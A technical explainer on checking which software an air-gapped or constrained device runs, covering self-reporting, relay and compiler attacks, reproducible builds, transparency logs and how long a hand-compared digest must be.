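# Human-verifiable software attestation on constrained and air-gapped systems

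## What software attestation is and whom it must withstand

Software attestation means obtaining evidence about which software a machine holds or runs. Computers mostly do this to each other over networks, but it is also needed where there is no network. For example, an engineer may need to find out what software a pump controller is running after a contractor updated it last month from a memory stick. The controller is air-gapped, meaning that it has no network connection to the outside. She can use its two-line screen, its few buttons and a sheet of paper she brought with her.

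The controller's software image is the exact bytes it should be running, including its firmware and fixed settings. She cannot compare those bytes directly, because even a 64-kilobyte image would fill more than forty pages when printed in hexadecimal. A cryptographic hash function solves that part of the problem by turning an input of any size into a digest, an output of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256, or 64 hexadecimal characters). The same bytes always produce the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different image that also produces it. Engineers use the word "measurement" for both the act of hashing software to record what it is and the resulting digest.

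The controller is the prover, a term that also covers whoever operates it, and the engineer is the verifier. The reference value is the digest she expects, which is written on her sheet of paper and must come from a source other than the controller. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for her comparison to be reliable. On this controller, it includes the code that reads the memory, the processor that computes the hash and the driver that puts characters on the screen.

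Between two computers the check usually takes the form of a short exchange, which De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, set out in four steps. The verifier sends a challenge, an unpredictable number. The prover computes a keyed checksum over the challenge and its program memory together:

H = MAC_K(challenge ‖ memory)

Here MAC is a message authentication code, K is a secret key that ordinary software on the prover cannot read, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The prover returns H, and the verifier checks whether H matches the memory contents it expects. *Remote Attestation*, a tutorial by Asokan and Paverd, lists two requirements for such evidence: authenticity, meaning that it represents the machine's real state, and freshness, meaning that it represents the current state. The key provides authenticity, and the challenge provides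 freshness. A bare digest shown on a two-line screen is computed with neither a key nor a challenge.

### The self-report problem

The self-report problem is that compromised software can display the digest of the genuine software. Genuine software computes this digest by hashing itself, but altered software can display a stored copy without hashing anything, because the digest of a known image is constant. The characters on the screen can therefore match the engineer's sheet exactly even when the software has been altered.

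Companies that stream films have the same difficulty. Educated Guesswork's *Do you know what your computer is running?* describes a service that tries to send a film only to an approved player. The service can ask for the player's version number or for a hash of the player, but either way it receives whatever the software at the other end was written to send. A hash is therefore no better evidence than a version number unless something other than the suspect software computes it.

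*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, Internet Engineering Task Force, 2023) makes this a structural requirement. It divides a machine into a target environment, which is the part being examined, and an attesting environment, which collects facts about the target and normally signs them. The target must be unable to tamper with the attesting environment or feed it false facts. Many small devices have no such division. According to the document, the only real isolation in a simple single-use product such as a Bluetooth speaker might be the sturdy housing.

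Opening the housing and reading the storage directly helps less than one would expect, because a solid-state drive contains a small computer with replaceable firmware. Educated Guesswork points out that altered firmware could return one set of bytes when the processor loads its program and a harmless set when someone inspects the drive. Graphics cards, USB controllers and even keyboards also contain processors, and the graphics card controls everything on the display. A microcontroller that keeps its program on the same chip has fewer of these additional processors to trust.

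### Why the user needs one device trusted from the start

A suspect machine cannot be trusted to report its own state, and having a trustworthy computer elsewhere examine it does not help the person at the keyboard. *Turtles All The Way Down* (McCune, Perrig and colleagues, 2007) explains why, using online banking as an example. The user's computer contains a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a chip that records which software was loaded and signs the record. The bank's server examines this record before it allows a login. If the server finds malware, the bank can refuse service, but it cannot safely warn the user because any warning has to appear on the infected computer. The malware can suppress the warning, announce that the check succeeded and display a false login page.

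McCune and colleagues considered ways to avoid relying on an infected computer's screen. Attackers can automatically forge automated text messages that lack authentication. A call from a bank employee is expensive, and an attacker can make the same call. AMD and Intel were preparing processors with protected channels between components, but those designs did not require an indicator to show the user that the channel was there.

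The user could instead check the laptop with her phone, but she has no more reason to trust the phone. It also runs complicated software and connects to the same internet, and checking it with a third device would raise the same problem. (The paper's title comes from the story of a woman who insists that the world rests on a tortoise, which rests on another, and so on down.) The paper concludes that the user needs one device that she trusts from the outset without having verified it, called the iTurtle. It favors this over a checking unit inside every product, partly because each manufacturer would design its own way of showing the result, and users would get confused or stop looking.

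The proposed device is a USB fob built around an ordinary microprocessor. Its software should be small enough to verify by formal proof or manual audit. It should hold no cryptographic secrets, because they would require tamper-resistant hardware and key replacement, and would cause problems whenever someone lost a fob. It should connect by wire, because a person cannot be sure which machine is responding over radio. A single light would show the result as red or green.

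The paper is frank about how much this leaves open, and it reports no prototype:

- What should the device verify? If a configuration is any ordered selection from the installed programs, ten programs already allow almost ten million configurations.
- Where do the reference values come from? A trusted third party could supply them, but the fob has no authenticated channel to that party. Alternatively the fob could treat the machine's state at first use as good, and then it cannot tell a legitimate upgrade from an attack.
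- What happens after a red light? Somebody has to restore the machine, and software on the machine is a poor candidate for the job.
- Why trust the fob? The manufacturer or a third party could certify it, and the authors did not find either answer satisfactory.

The first of these questions mostly does not arise for a controller with a single fixed image, which is a good reason to study constrained machines. The ban on secrets seems more limiting on closer inspection, because without cryptography the fob cannot authenticate the machine at the other end of the cable. A user with several machines therefore has no automatic way to make the fob apply the right reference value.

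### Whom a design must withstand

Asokan and Paverd sort adversaries into those on the network, those who run malware on the device and those with physical access to it. A person standing at the machine will find it more useful to ask who wants to deceive her and what that party can access.

| Adversary | What it can change | What usually stays out of its reach | Designs meant for it |
|---|---|---|---|
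| Malware that arrives by network or removable media | Any writable program or setting, and whatever the screen shows | Read-only memory, wiring, a reference value on paper | Chips that measure software before it runs; challenges that cover all of memory; timed answers |
| A malicious update or supplier | The image before it reaches the machine, and perhaps the digest published with it | Copies of the source code in other hands | Reproducible builds and independently obtained reference values |
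| Someone with brief physical access | Stored software, replaceable parts, labels on the case | Secrets inside a chip that resists quick extraction | Chips that release a secret only to the expected software; seals and records of custody |
| An owner who wants to deceive an inspector | Software, hardware, the room, and the supply of other genuine machines | Equipment that the inspector brings and keeps in hand | A separate checking device, as in arms-control inspection |

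A digest comparison cannot detect a malicious supplier who puts bad code in the official image, because the controller is running exactly what the reference value describes. Protection has to come earlier, from people who read the source code and from a reproducible build, a process that gives anyone with the same source code the same bytes. Equipment should not be trusted just because it is new, either. *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) cites iPods and digital photo frames that were sold with viruses on them.

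Physical attacks now cost less than many designs assume. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that place hardware on a server's memory bus for less than $1,000. Intel and AMD explicitly exclude such attacks from what their processors' protected environments guard against. Much of a machine's security therefore depends on who has had custody of it. Educated Guesswork reaches the same conclusion about voting machines, where it is prudent to assume that a machine has been compromised once a potential attacker has had it. Maricopa County in Arizona replaced machines that had been improperly secured during an audit.

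The system's owner is the hardest adversary, and one that ordinary computer security rarely faces. A bank customer wants the check to work, but an owner under inspection may want it to fail unnoticed and has months to prepare. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this, writing that in many cases the owner must be unable to modify the attesting environment or extract its keys. That is much harder to require where the owner chose the hardware than on a phone whose maker designed the chip.

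### The relay attack

Adding a challenge stops a machine from displaying a stored answer, but it does not show which machine computed the answer. In a relay attack, the machine being checked passes the challenge to a genuine one and returns its reply. McCune and colleagues noted in a single sentence that a wired connection does not prevent this. A year later, Parno devoted a paper to the relay attack and named it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

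The weakness is that the manufacturer's certificate shows that a public key belongs to some genuine TPM but does not identify the computer that contains it. Parno formalized the problem in predicate logic. Alice vouches for the physical security of her computer C, and by his axioms a TPM on a physically secure computer is trustworthy and makes the computer trustworthy. Another axiom, which reflects ordinary practice, is that if a computer reports that a particular TPM is installed on it, then the TPM is on it. Suppose malware on C reports the attacker's TPM as C's own. The axioms then imply that this TPM is on C and that C is trustworthy. But the attacker's TPM is also in a machine that is not physically secure, which makes the TPM and any computer containing it untrustworthy, so the axioms also imply that C is untrustworthy.

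Cutting the network is not enough to stop the attack, and for air-gapped machines this is the most important part of the paper. The proof does not involve a network. An attacker who physically possesses a genuine TPM can extract its private key and supply it to the malware in advance. The infected machine then gives correct answers with no outside help. Limits on response time did not solve the problem for the TPMs of the day, because they took half a second or more to produce a signature, and light can circle the earth in about a quarter of that time.

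Parno would replace the computer's own report about its TPM, which is the faulty step, with better evidence. A port wired straight to the TPM gives the strongest assurance, but manufacturers would have to agree on a new connector. In practice, he would print a hash of the TPM's public key on the case as letters and digits, which the user enters into her checking device. The hash is awkward to type, and in a public place somebody could cover the label with a false one.

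Later work has made the problem look harder. In *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020) considered a security chip that answers only when a challenge arrives over a verified cable. An accomplice can plug an identical cable into the genuine device and repeat the challenge there. They argued that a machine can retransmit anything that another machine with the same interfaces can transmit. They also reviewed schemes that rely on the user's judgement. In one, the user photographs a scene of her choice and checks that the chip reports the same picture. But an attacker can show that scene on a display in front of the genuine device, and she could not tell the two photographs apart.

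Their own proposal uses a fingerprint as part of the challenge. The user touches the verifier's sensor and then the machine's sensor. The verifier locks a number with her fingerprint, and only a chip wired to the machine's sensor can recover it. This depends on nobody having copied the fingerprint beforehand, and it does not cover attacks on the hardware. It also needs a fingerprint sensor, which a pump controller does not have.

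Relay attacks remain a concern for large servers. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are processor features that isolate a program and sign a measurement of it. Rezabek and colleagues observe that TEE attestations certify what code is running but not where, and they propose tying the evidence to one physical chassis. *PRA-TLS* (2026) and *TEE Anchor* (2026) both list relay attacks among the threats a new protocol must defeat.

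The engineer can face a simpler form of the attack. Educated Guesswork describes a hypothetical phone modified to forward every touch to a genuine phone and show the genuine phone's screen to the user. A dishonest owner could do the same with a second controller in the next room or inside the same cabinet.

### The gap between the check and the use

Even a perfect check shows only the state of the software at the moment of the check. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon give the example of a city's electricity meters, which are attested once per billing cycle. Altered software could report false readings for weeks and restore the proper program just before the check. Keeping the schedule secret does not help much, because malware can watch the channel that carries the request and erase itself when the request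 arrives. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols (2024)*, a survey of methods for attesting many devices together, adds the delay attack, in which attackers hold back the request until their work is done.

One response is to measure more often. In *ERASMUS* (2017), the device measures itself on a schedule that malware cannot influence and stores the results for later collection. Deleting or altering a stored result reveals the malware. Malware that enters and leaves between two measurements still escapes detection, and De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon argue that measuring often enough to catch it could leave the device too little processor time for its real work.

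They instead add a small hardware monitor that records when program memory last changed. The record is kept in a protected region that the attestation also covers, so the verifier learns how long the current software has been in place. The monitor detects changes after the fact but does not prevent them.

Read-only program memory would prevent it. They reject that option for their devices because it rules out remote updates, or all updates if the memory is permanently fixed. The first objection matters much less on an air-gapped machine, where somebody has to carry each update in anyway. A physical switch that blocks writing during normal operation seems a reasonable compromise there, though it doesn't stop a visitor who can reach the switch.

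An unchanged image does not guarantee unchanged behaviour either. Asokan and Paverd point out that measuring programs as they load misses attacks that hijack a genuine program while it runs, for instance by making it execute its own instructions in an order its developers never intended. The digest remains correct during such an attack. Some gap is unavoidable, because a machine's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence. Birkholz and colleagues accept this and leave the verifier to decide how old is too old. An engineer who checks the controller on Monday morning is making that decision, even if she doesn't realise it.

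### What an air gap removes and what it leaves

An air-gapped machine has no remote verifier and no live revocation, both of which ordinary attestation relies on. The architecture of Birkholz and colleagues treats an unreachable verifier as one way the process can fail, and on an air-gapped machine the verifier is always unreachable. If a manufacturer discovers that a signing key has leaked, or withdraws a version with a serious flaw, people at the site find out only when somebody brings the news. Reference values also go out of date. If they are checked against an old printed sheet, a legitimate update will look like tampering, and a version the manufacturer has since declared unsafe will still pass.

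Freshness is easier to preserve, because the engineer can supply a challenge by hand, with dice if necessary. A challenge doesn't require a clock on the prover, unlike signed timestamps, which require a trustworthy one synchronised with the verifier's.

The air gap also blocks remote attackers and any relay that depends on a live connection. It does not block attacks through memory sticks, suppliers, visitors or the owner, and it does not change the self-report problem. Someone also has to establish that the gap exists, and Parno remarks that it may be hard to tell whether an infected laptop's wireless interface is on. When the owner is the adversary, the inspector has to verify the claim that the machine has no network connection.

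## Turning a software image into one digest, and knowing what it should be

The engineer's sheet of paper has to show the digest that a genuine controller would produce. This requires a fixed procedure for turning the controller's bytes into a digest, and someone must have applied the same procedure to the genuine image without using the controller.

The recipe has to specify which bytes to read, in what order, and which hash function to use. For a flash chip, it can specify reading from address zero to the end. A disk's raw bytes include remnants of deleted files and records of when programs last opened each file, so two disks with identical software rarely match byte for byte. A recipe for a disk may instead list the files to read, sorted by name.

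### Three ways to form the digest

The simplest construction hashes all the bytes in one pass:

D = H(b₁ ‖ b₂ ‖ … ‖ bₙ)

SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time and carries only 32 bytes of state from one block to the next, so a tiny microcontroller can hash the contents of a chip much larger than its working memory. But with a single digest for the whole image, the engineer cannot check one file without hashing everything again, and a mismatch doesn't show where the difference is. Joining files end to end also loses the boundaries between them. A file containing "ab" followed by one containing "c" produces the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc", so the recipe should add each file's name and length to the input.

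A Merkle tree hashes each file or block separately and then hashes the digests in pairs until only one remains, the root hash. For four files:

root = H( H( H(f₁) ‖ H(f₂) ) ‖ H( H(f₃) ‖ H(f₄) ) )

Practical designs put a marker byte before each input so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a file. Anyone who knows the root hash can check one file using one extra digest per level of the tree. A 4-gigabyte disk divided into 4-kilobyte blocks has about a million blocks, so its tree has twenty levels and checking a block takes twenty digests, or 640 bytes. Storing the whole tree would take about 64 megabytes, but a device that only needs the root can discard most digests as it goes.

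Measured boot, in which each stage of startup hashes the next stage before starting it, uses a running register. The register begins at zero, and each component updates it:

new = H(old ‖ H(component))

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes confidential virtual machines, which are whole virtual machines running inside a TEE. The processor combines the firmware, kernel, initial file system, user programs and deployed workload into one value in this way. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, because that would require finding a component whose hash leads to that value. The final value is hard to interpret by itself, so machines usually also keep a log of the components. The log doesn't need protection, because a verifier can replay it, and the result will not match the register if anyone has altered an entry.

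*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how Linux extends this beyond startup. Its Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes files as programs access them and adds each hash to a protected register. The verifier checks the log against the register and then judges each entry, for instance by refusing a library version with a known flaw.

| Construction | Working memory | Checking one file | Effect of a changed order |
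|---|---|---|---|
| One hash over all bytes | A few hundred bytes | Requires hashing everything again | Changes the digest |
| Merkle tree | About one digest per level, or the whole tree if stored | Requires the file and one digest per level | Changes the root hash, because each file has a fixed position |
| Running register | One digest, plus a log | Requires the log | Changes the result, and the order is that of loading |

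In a toy example with four files, a digest is a number from 0 to 99, and the rule for combining digests x and y is to take the last two digits of 3x + 7y + 1. Unlike a real hash function, this rule is easy to reverse. The controller's startup code has the digest 12, its operating system 58, its control program 80 and its settings 26.

- **Merkle tree:** 12 and 58 give 43, 80 and 26 give 23, and 43 and 23 give a root of 91. If someone alters the settings so that their digest becomes 27, the root becomes 40. To check the settings alone, the engineer needs the settings file and the numbers 80 and 43. She hashes the file to get 26, combines 80 with 26 to get 23, and combines 43 with 23 to get 91.
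- **Running register:** starting from 0, the four files give 85, 62, 47 and finally 24. If the controller loads its settings before the control program, the last two values become 69 and 68.

The register's value depends on the order in which programs load, so a machine that starts several in parallel may produce a different value each time even though nothing is wrong. The verifier then has to rely on the log.

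### What the digest leaves out

If the hash covers only the program, the rest of the chip can contain anything, including an attacker's code. Hashing the unused memory too helps only if the verifier knows what that memory should contain.

Settings are also easy to overlook. A genuine control program has the same digest whether its password check is switched on or off. But if the recipe includes settings that differ from machine to machine, such as a serial number or a sensor calibration, every controller needs its own reference value. A separate digest for the settings avoids this. Imamura describes such an arrangement for containers, which are programs packaged with the libraries they need. A dedicated field in the signed report holds the digest of a policy file, which lists the digests of the permitted containers. The verifier checks the base system, the policy and the container in turn.

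The main processor often cannot read the firmware in drives, graphics cards and other secondary controllers, so a digest of main storage does not cover that firmware. It also does not cover software that arrives after the digest is computed. Imamura notes that a TEE's launch measurement covers only the TEE's initial state, and that a shared library installed on the machine can change without changing the application's digest.

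Including too much in the image also causes problems. Suppose the controller adds a line to a log file each time a pump starts. If the image includes that log, every pump start changes the digest, so no reference value would match for long and the engineer would soon learn to ignore mismatches.

The usual solution is to put programs and fixed settings on a read-only partition that the digest covers, and to keep logs and other changing data on a writable partition outside the digest. Android phones do this. Small data structures contain the digests or root hashes of the read-only partitions, and one value, the VBMeta digest, covers those structures. The phone can check each block against a Merkle tree as it reads the block, so it does not have to hash gigabytes at every start. Android's documentation suggests that someone who receives the VBMeta digest in hardware-backed evidence can compare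 it with a list of digests for known good operating systems.

Nothing on the writable partition should be able to run as a program, but this is hard to guarantee. A genuine interpreter will run any script stored there if its settings permit it, and a malformed data file can trigger a flaw in a genuine program. The software on the read-only side therefore has to treat everything on the writable partition as potentially hostile.

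### From source code to a reference value

Users cannot detect malicious code in the official image by checking it against the manufacturer's own digest. Building everything from source removes the dependence on vendors, but a speaker at FOSDEM (2024), a conference for open-source developers, pointed out that others must then trust whoever does the building as the one remaining vendor.

A manufacturer may also ship malicious code without knowing it. In 2020, intruders on SolarWinds' build server added code to updates for network management software without changing the source code repository (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025, *Attestable Builds*). In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression package, the attacker hid a malicious file in the release archive and left it out of the repository. A reproducible build gives outsiders a chance to notice such additions by building from the public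 source and comparing digests.

Getting identical bytes from repeated builds is difficult because compilers insert the build time, linkers record the full path of the folder they ran in, and parallel builds produce output in varying order. Arko and Asad observe that a single non-reproducible component in the chain breaks the guarantee. They also distinguish reproducible output from a reproducible environment, such as the one the package manager Nix provides, because a fixed compiler with fixed inputs can still produce different bytes. According to Hugenroth and colleagues, the Linux distribution Debian needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of its packages that nobody could reproduce fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release.

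Firmware can also be hard to reproduce because it may contain signatures. A phone's firmware image, for example, may include a bootloader that the manufacturer signed during the build. A rebuilder without the private key cannot produce the same signature, and typical signature algorithms use a new unpredictable number each time to avoid leaking the key, so the signature changes even when the code does not. She could compare the images with the signature removed if the recipe specifies exactly where it is. A pump controller's image should otherwise be easier to reproduce than Debian, since it depends on far fewer packages. Access to the build tools is more likely to be the obstacle. Hugenroth and colleagues note that vendors often withhold the compiler or build process for licensing reasons even when they share the source.

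Hugenroth and colleagues argue that reproducible builds improve security only when independent builders continuously check what the vendor distributes. Reproducible Builds' *Sharing certifications* describes a Debian proposal to let several developers upload signatures stating that they reproduced a build. An engineer could then require, say, three signatures from people who do not work together. But Muto and Suzaki (2026) point out in *Attestable Build Chain* that matching results do not show what happened during the build, and every builder may have used the same bad compiler.

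### Thompson's compiler attack and Wheeler's reply

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, demonstrated a malicious compiler in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, recounts the attack and credits its first public description to Karger and Schell, who examined the Multics operating system. Thompson altered a C compiler so that it recognized two programs. When it compiled the login program, it added a backdoor. When it compiled the compiler, it added both alterations to the new copy. Thompson could then remove every trace from the source code, because each compiler binary would pass the alterations on to the next. He used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

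Reproducible builds do not help here, since everyone who uses the altered compiler gets the same bytes, including the backdoor. Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler. He traces the idea to a 1998 post by Henry Spencer. Let c(s, X) be the binary produced by compiling source code s with compiler X. Let A be the suspect compiler binary, s_A its claimed source code, and T the second compiler.

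1. Compile s_A with A and confirm that c(s_A, A) = A. This shows that the compiler can reproduce itself. It does not rule out malice, because Thompson's compiler would pass.
2. Compile s_A with T to obtain a new compiler, B₁ = c(s_A, T).
3. Compile s_A with B₁ to obtain B₂ = c(s_A, B₁), and compare B₂ with A bit for bit.

B₁ will normally differ from A because T chooses different machine instructions, but it should still behave as s_A specifies. If A is an untampered build of s_A, A and B₁ are two builds of the same compiler and should turn the same source into the same bytes, which makes B₂ identical to A. If A contains a Trojan horse that is absent from s_A, B₂ will lack it and the comparison will fail.

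Wheeler allows T to be slow and even malicious, as long as this does not affect the result. To pass the test, an attacker would have to subvert both compilers so that they lead to the same altered bytes. The malicious code could also be in the operating system or the libraries that the compiler uses, so it seems sensible to run T on a different kind of machine. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), describes the method at length. A pass shows that the source code accurately represents the binary, but somebody still has to read the source code.

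Verifiers may eventually be able to avoid rebuilding the software. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) ran a compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a short mathematical proof that a given program ran correctly on a given input. Checking the proof takes less time than repeating the compilation. Their prototype handled all 252 test files, 52 of them from two widely used cryptography libraries. But it used an educational compiler of about 10,000 lines that outputs assembly code, so proving a complete firmware build is a much larger job. Both parties must also agree on the compiler binary beforehand, and the proof would still pass if that binary contained a backdoor like Thompson's.

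### Transparency logs and witnesses

A supplier could prepare a malicious image for one customer and send that customer a matching digest. Independent rebuilders would never see the image. A transparency log addresses this by listing every release in a public, append-only record, so a customer can refuse anything not listed.

The entries form the leaves of a Merkle tree. Google (2023) explains the two proofs that users of its Pixel firmware log need. An inclusion proof shows that a version is in the tree, and it works the same way as the engineer's check of one settings file against a root hash. A consistency proof shows that the root hash has changed only because the log gained new entries.

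A dishonest log operator could still keep two lists and show one of them only to the target, which is called a split view. Witnesses make this harder. Each witness adds its signature to the log's latest checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's root hash, only if the checkpoint is consistent with those it signed before. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness can show that a log is append-only, but showing that everyone sees the same log takes several, such as a required number from a fixed pool. Witnesses do not examine the entries, so malicious firmware can remain in a correctly signed log until someone who monitors the contents notices it.

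ArmoredWitness is a small device built to serve as a witness, and its developers also log its own firmware. ArmoredWitness' *Transparency* explains that each log entry is a manifest naming the exact source code version, the compiler version, the build settings and the SHA-256 digest of the resulting firmware. A public program follows the log and tries to reproduce every entry. In one example, the manifest gives the digest in a 44-character encoding that begins "lLPLT5", while the download address gives the same digest in hexadecimal, beginning "94b3cb", so a person comparing the two would wrongly conclude that they did not match.

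An update reaches the device as a bundle containing the firmware, its manifest, the manifest's position in the log, an inclusion proof and a checkpoint. The device verifies the log's signature on the checkpoint, recomputes the root hash from the manifest and the proof, and compares the firmware's digest with the one in the manifest. It stores the bundle and checks it again at every start. The bootloader checks the operating system, which checks the application. None of these checks requires a network connection, so the design could work on an air-gapped machine with enough computing power.

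The developers acknowledge they could have installed the firmware with a secret tool that defeats all of this. Each custodian can therefore set a switch on the device, start a recovery image taken from the log, and use another computer to read the storage and check it against the log. The recovery image runs on the device, so this check still relies on the processor's built-in startup code. Transparency.dev reports fifteen deployed devices with a single team behind them, and says more independent operators would strengthen the system.

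### Getting the value to an offline site

The engineer cannot verify an inclusion proof on a two-line screen. She has to do it at her office, preferably on two unrelated computers in case one is infected, and write down the digest. The digest should travel separately from the update. If the same contractor brings both the memory stick and the sheet of paper, the contractor could have replaced both with a matching pair.

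A signature on the reference value is weaker evidence than it appears, because it identifies the signer but doesn't show the conditions under which the signing took place. Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias (2024) stress this limitation in *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing*, citing attacks on the software tools ESLint and Codecov in which attackers produced signatures that passed verification.

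A more capable offline machine can remember the last checkpoint it accepted. The installation tool in a firmware transparency demonstration on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, refuses an update unless it comes with a consistency proof linking the log's previous state to the new one. Such a machine can detect at each visit whether anyone has rewritten the log since the previous visit. Hugenroth and colleagues also require up-to-date inclusion proofs, so that users learn of withdrawn versions, but an isolated site can receive new proofs only when someone visits.

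An old release with a serious flaw can still have a valid signature, a log entry and a reproducible build, so an attacker who reinstalls it will pass all the checks described so far. ArmoredWitness prevents this by using replay-protected storage to record the highest version that has started successfully, and it halts if the running version is older. Android stores rollback indexes for the same purpose. Such a counter doesn't protect a machine that never received the fix, because its stored number is still low. The counter also prevents a plant from going back to the previous version when an update breaks a pump.

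If a controller has no protected storage, the engineer has to rely on the printed sheet to rule out outdated versions. The sheet should list only the versions that are currently acceptable and give a date after which the engineer must obtain a new one.

### A digest identifies software but does not vouch for it

Imamura cites Sadeghi and Stüble's 2004 point that a digest only identifies a program and doesn't guarantee how it behaves. People can read the code that the digest identifies if the source is open, but if it is proprietary, as it often is on industrial equipment, the verifier learns only that software with that digest is running.

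Hugenroth and colleagues' attestable build connects the digest to source code without anyone repeating the build. A publicly known machine image starts inside a TEE and downloads the source code. A protected program called the Enclave Client records the source code's hash before the build begins. The build runs in a sandbox inside the TEE, because build scripts can execute arbitrary code and might otherwise tamper with the record. The hardware then signs a statement covering the machine image, the source hash and the hash of the finished program. The process added 42 seconds of startup time and about 14% to the build time, or up to 68% with a hardened sandbox. It built the Clang compiler without changes to the code.

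The scheme relies on the TEE hardware, an honest transparency log and sound build tools. The verifier also has to know the correct measurement of the first machine image, which Hugenroth and colleagues recommend producing with a reproducible build. Arko and Asad say their employer's system uses one. They exclude invasive physical attacks by whoever hosts the machine. Hugenroth and colleagues also suggest running the same reproducible build on TEEs from several vendors to reduce dependence on any one chip maker. If the results agree, the user is safe as long as at least one vendor is honest.

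Imamura's attestable audit adds evidence about quality without disclosing the code. A build tool and an audit tool each run inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a record of what each one did:

- build record = (h_S, h_C, m_B)
- audit record = (h_S, h_C, h_X, audit settings, verdict)

Here h_S is the digest of the source code, h_C that of the build settings, m_B the measurement of the finished program, and h_X the digest of any private supporting material, such as a formal proof. The verifier checks that both records contain the same h_S and h_C, and that m_B equals the measurement of the running machine. If both checks pass, the running program came from the code the tool audited. The audit can also cover content other than source code, such as language model weights.

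The running machine does not need a TEE, because the verifier only compares digests. In principle, the engineer could check the records at her office and carry m_B to the pump controller on paper, though she would still need a trustworthy way to measure the controller.

The build and audit tools must be open to inspection, or users will have to trust whoever supplies them. The hardware is also a weak point. Imamura cites TEE.fail, a cheap attack on the memory bus that extracted the signing keys of current TEEs and would let an attacker forge both records. He therefore recommends that a neutral party, rather than the developer, host the machines. His prototype covers only a small part of the design. It runs a syntax check and a security scanner on a Python script and produces the signed audit record.

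A developer can also run many audits and show only the favorable ones, so Imamura advises verifiers to specify in advance which audits they require. Verifiers also have to judge how much assurance a favorable result gives. If the audit tool tests a program with large numbers of unusual inputs, a clean result means only that no failure occurred during that run.

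## How long the digest must be

If the recipe uses SHA-256, the reference value on the engineer's sheet has 64 hexadecimal characters, but she would rather compare only eight. She can shorten it by keeping only the first n bits, because every bit of a good hash function's output is equally hard to predict. The number of bits she must keep depends on how long an attacker can search before she looks at the screen, and on whether the attacker helped produce the genuine image.

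### Matching a fixed digest

An attacker may want an altered image whose n-bit digest equals the one on the sheet. The best known method is to change the altered image slightly, hash it and repeat until the digests match. Each try succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the search takes about 2ⁿ tries.

A trillion (10¹²) tries a second is a reasonable speed to assume. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that one RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, computed 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so about 36 such cards would be enough. At that speed:

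- 32 bits take about 4 milliseconds.
- 48 bits take under 5 minutes.
- 64 bits take about 7 months.
- 80 bits take about 38,000 years.

A government could search much faster with purpose-built chips. The Bitcoin network, which consists of such chips, computes more than 10²¹ hashes a second, according to Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026). Mining machines cannot search for firmware images, but equally fast hardware built for that purpose would make 2⁸⁰ tries in about 20 minutes and 2¹²⁸ in roughly 11 billion years. Eighty bits therefore seem enough against a criminal with a room full of graphics cards, and 128 bits against anyone. A two-line screen with sixteen characters per line fits exactly 128 bits in hexadecimal.

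A sheet that lists several acceptable versions gives the attacker several targets. Eight versions make the search eight times shorter, which costs three bits.

### When the attacker also prepares the good image

A malicious supplier has an easier task because it controls both images. It can prepare many variants of the good image and many of the bad one, then look for a good variant and a bad variant with the same digest. With q variants of each, there are q² pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ for an n-bit digest, so a match becomes likely once q reaches about 2^(n/2).

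With the two-digit toy digests, an attacker who must produce the digest 91 needs about a hundred tries. If the attacker can instead prepare ten good variants and ten bad ones, there is about a 63% chance that a good one and a bad one share a digest.

The supplier can then give reviewers the good variant and ship the bad one to a single customer. A 64-bit digest fails against this attack within milliseconds, and a 128-bit digest lasts about a year. A digest needs 160 bits to keep the attacker's work at 2⁸⁰, and the full 256 bits to keep it at 2¹²⁸. An outside contributor who can choose a few meaningless bytes in the good image has the same advantage as the supplier. A transparency log that records all 256 bits does not help an engineer whose sheet shows only 64 of them.

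### Large images and slow hashes

Hashing a four-gigabyte image takes much longer than hashing a short password, but an attacker has to do it only once. Because SHA-256 carries only a small state from block to block, the attacker can hash the altered image up to the last block, save the state and vary only the end. Each try then takes about as much work as hashing one block, however large the image is. A Merkle tree adds only between four and five bits of work per try, because changing one block of a 4-gigabyte disk means recomputing twenty digests on the way to the root.

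A recipe that reads the whole image twice in a row would remove the shortcut, because a change at the end of the first reading affects everything in the second. A 64-kilobyte image has 1,024 blocks, so each try would take about a thousand times more computation, which adds ten bits of security, while the controller would do only twice the work.

Repeating the hash has a similar effect. If the recipe hashes the digest again r times, each try takes an attacker about r times as much computation, which adds log₂ r bits of work. Signal and WhatsApp repeat the hash 5,200 times when they compute the fingerprints users compare to check each other's keys. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) gives the gain as 12.3 bits.

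Hash functions designed for passwords can slow a graphics card further. In tests that Tom's Hardware reports, the RTX 5090 managed about 305,000 tries a second with bcrypt, one such function, against 27.7 billion with SHA-256, a gap of 16.5 bits. afd (2025), in *[Benchmark] GeForce RTX 5090*, posted results to a password-recovery forum showing that a scheme with 5,000 rounds of SHA-512 ran about 10,000 times slower than a single SHA-512, although another member warned that the card was not properly tuned.

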